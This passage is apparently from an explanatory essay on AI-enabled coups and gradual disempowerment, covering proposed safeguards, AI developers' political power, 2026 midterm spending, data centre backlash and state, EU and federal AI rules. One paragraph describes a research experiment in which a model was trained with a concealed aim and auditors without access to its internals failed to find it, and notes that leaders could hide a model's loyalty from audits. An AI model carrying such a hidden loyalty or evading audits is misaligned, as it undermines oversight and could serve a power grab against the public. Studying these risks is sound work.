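Forecasts that AI will replace most human labour are disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, so AI's largest effects will take decades, and that much human work will shift to supervising AI. If they are right, people have time to adapt. But a coup would require less automation than full disempowerment, because a leader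 would have to replace only the people who could stop him.

### Safeguards and what they depend on

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes most of the safeguards below, while the last two are among those in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power | Training that works reliably, and a way to decide who is acting lawfully when leaders disagree |
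| Audits for concealed loyalties | Auditors with full access, and methods that can find what a skilled builder has hidden |
| Several suppliers of AI for armies and governments | Suppliers that are truly independent of one another |
| Sharing the strongest systems with several institutions | Leaders who are willing to give up an advantage, and security against theft |
| Human control of critical decisions | Acceptance of slower and costlier work, even when rivals automate |
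| Taxes on AI income to support people | A government that still answers to those people |

An experiment published by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could see neither the model's internal workings nor its training data, failed. Company leaders who wanted to hide a model's loyalty would try much harder than these researchers did, and could keep auditors away from the evidence.

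The safeguards also work better if governments adopt them early. A tax on AI companies is fairly easy to pass while most voters have jobs and the companies are small relative to the state. Later, the government may depend on those companies for its income. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### The developers' own power

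AI companies already make decisions that affect millions of people who did not elect them. Their employees can sometimes restrain them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation after many employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But employees don't necessarily act for the public. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If AI took over the employees' work, the companies' leaders would no longer need to worry about either kind of protest.

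Governments have mixed motives for supervising these companies. Veitch notes that many governments buy surveillance and security technology from the same firms and are reluctant to reveal how they use it.

The companies and their investors also spend money on elections. In the 2026 US midterms, NDTV Profit reports, Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Public First also relies on industry money. Half of the $80 million it had raised earlier in the campaign came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour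 tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on AI safety, lost his primary after Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

### From public concern to binding rules

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many had campaigned against data centres. But voters cared more about the economy, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but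 still voted mainly for Republicans.

Voters had more direct success in local ballots. They approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 measures, though some were only advisory, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* reports that more than 500 local jurisdictions had already imposed bans or moratoriums. AI companies can do without many workers more easily than they can do without land and electricity, so people who live near a proposed site have leverage. They mostly used it for local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey that asked people to explain opposition to data centres; 28% mentioned environmental harm and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Developers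 can also build elsewhere, and banning a building doesn't limit what anyone does with the AI.

State laws come closer to regulating the developers themselves. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Colorado, however, replaced its broad 2024 law with a weaker one based on giving notice after the US Justice Department and xAI sued, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). In the European Union, makers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, the systems that matter most in a coup.

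The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, among other risks. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A thorough audit might uncover a concealed loyalty, but a company could legally refuse to be audited.

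Congress could turn some of these promises into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. The bill would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 votes the bill would normally need. The president could also veto it, since the administration prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Trahan would need many Republican votes.
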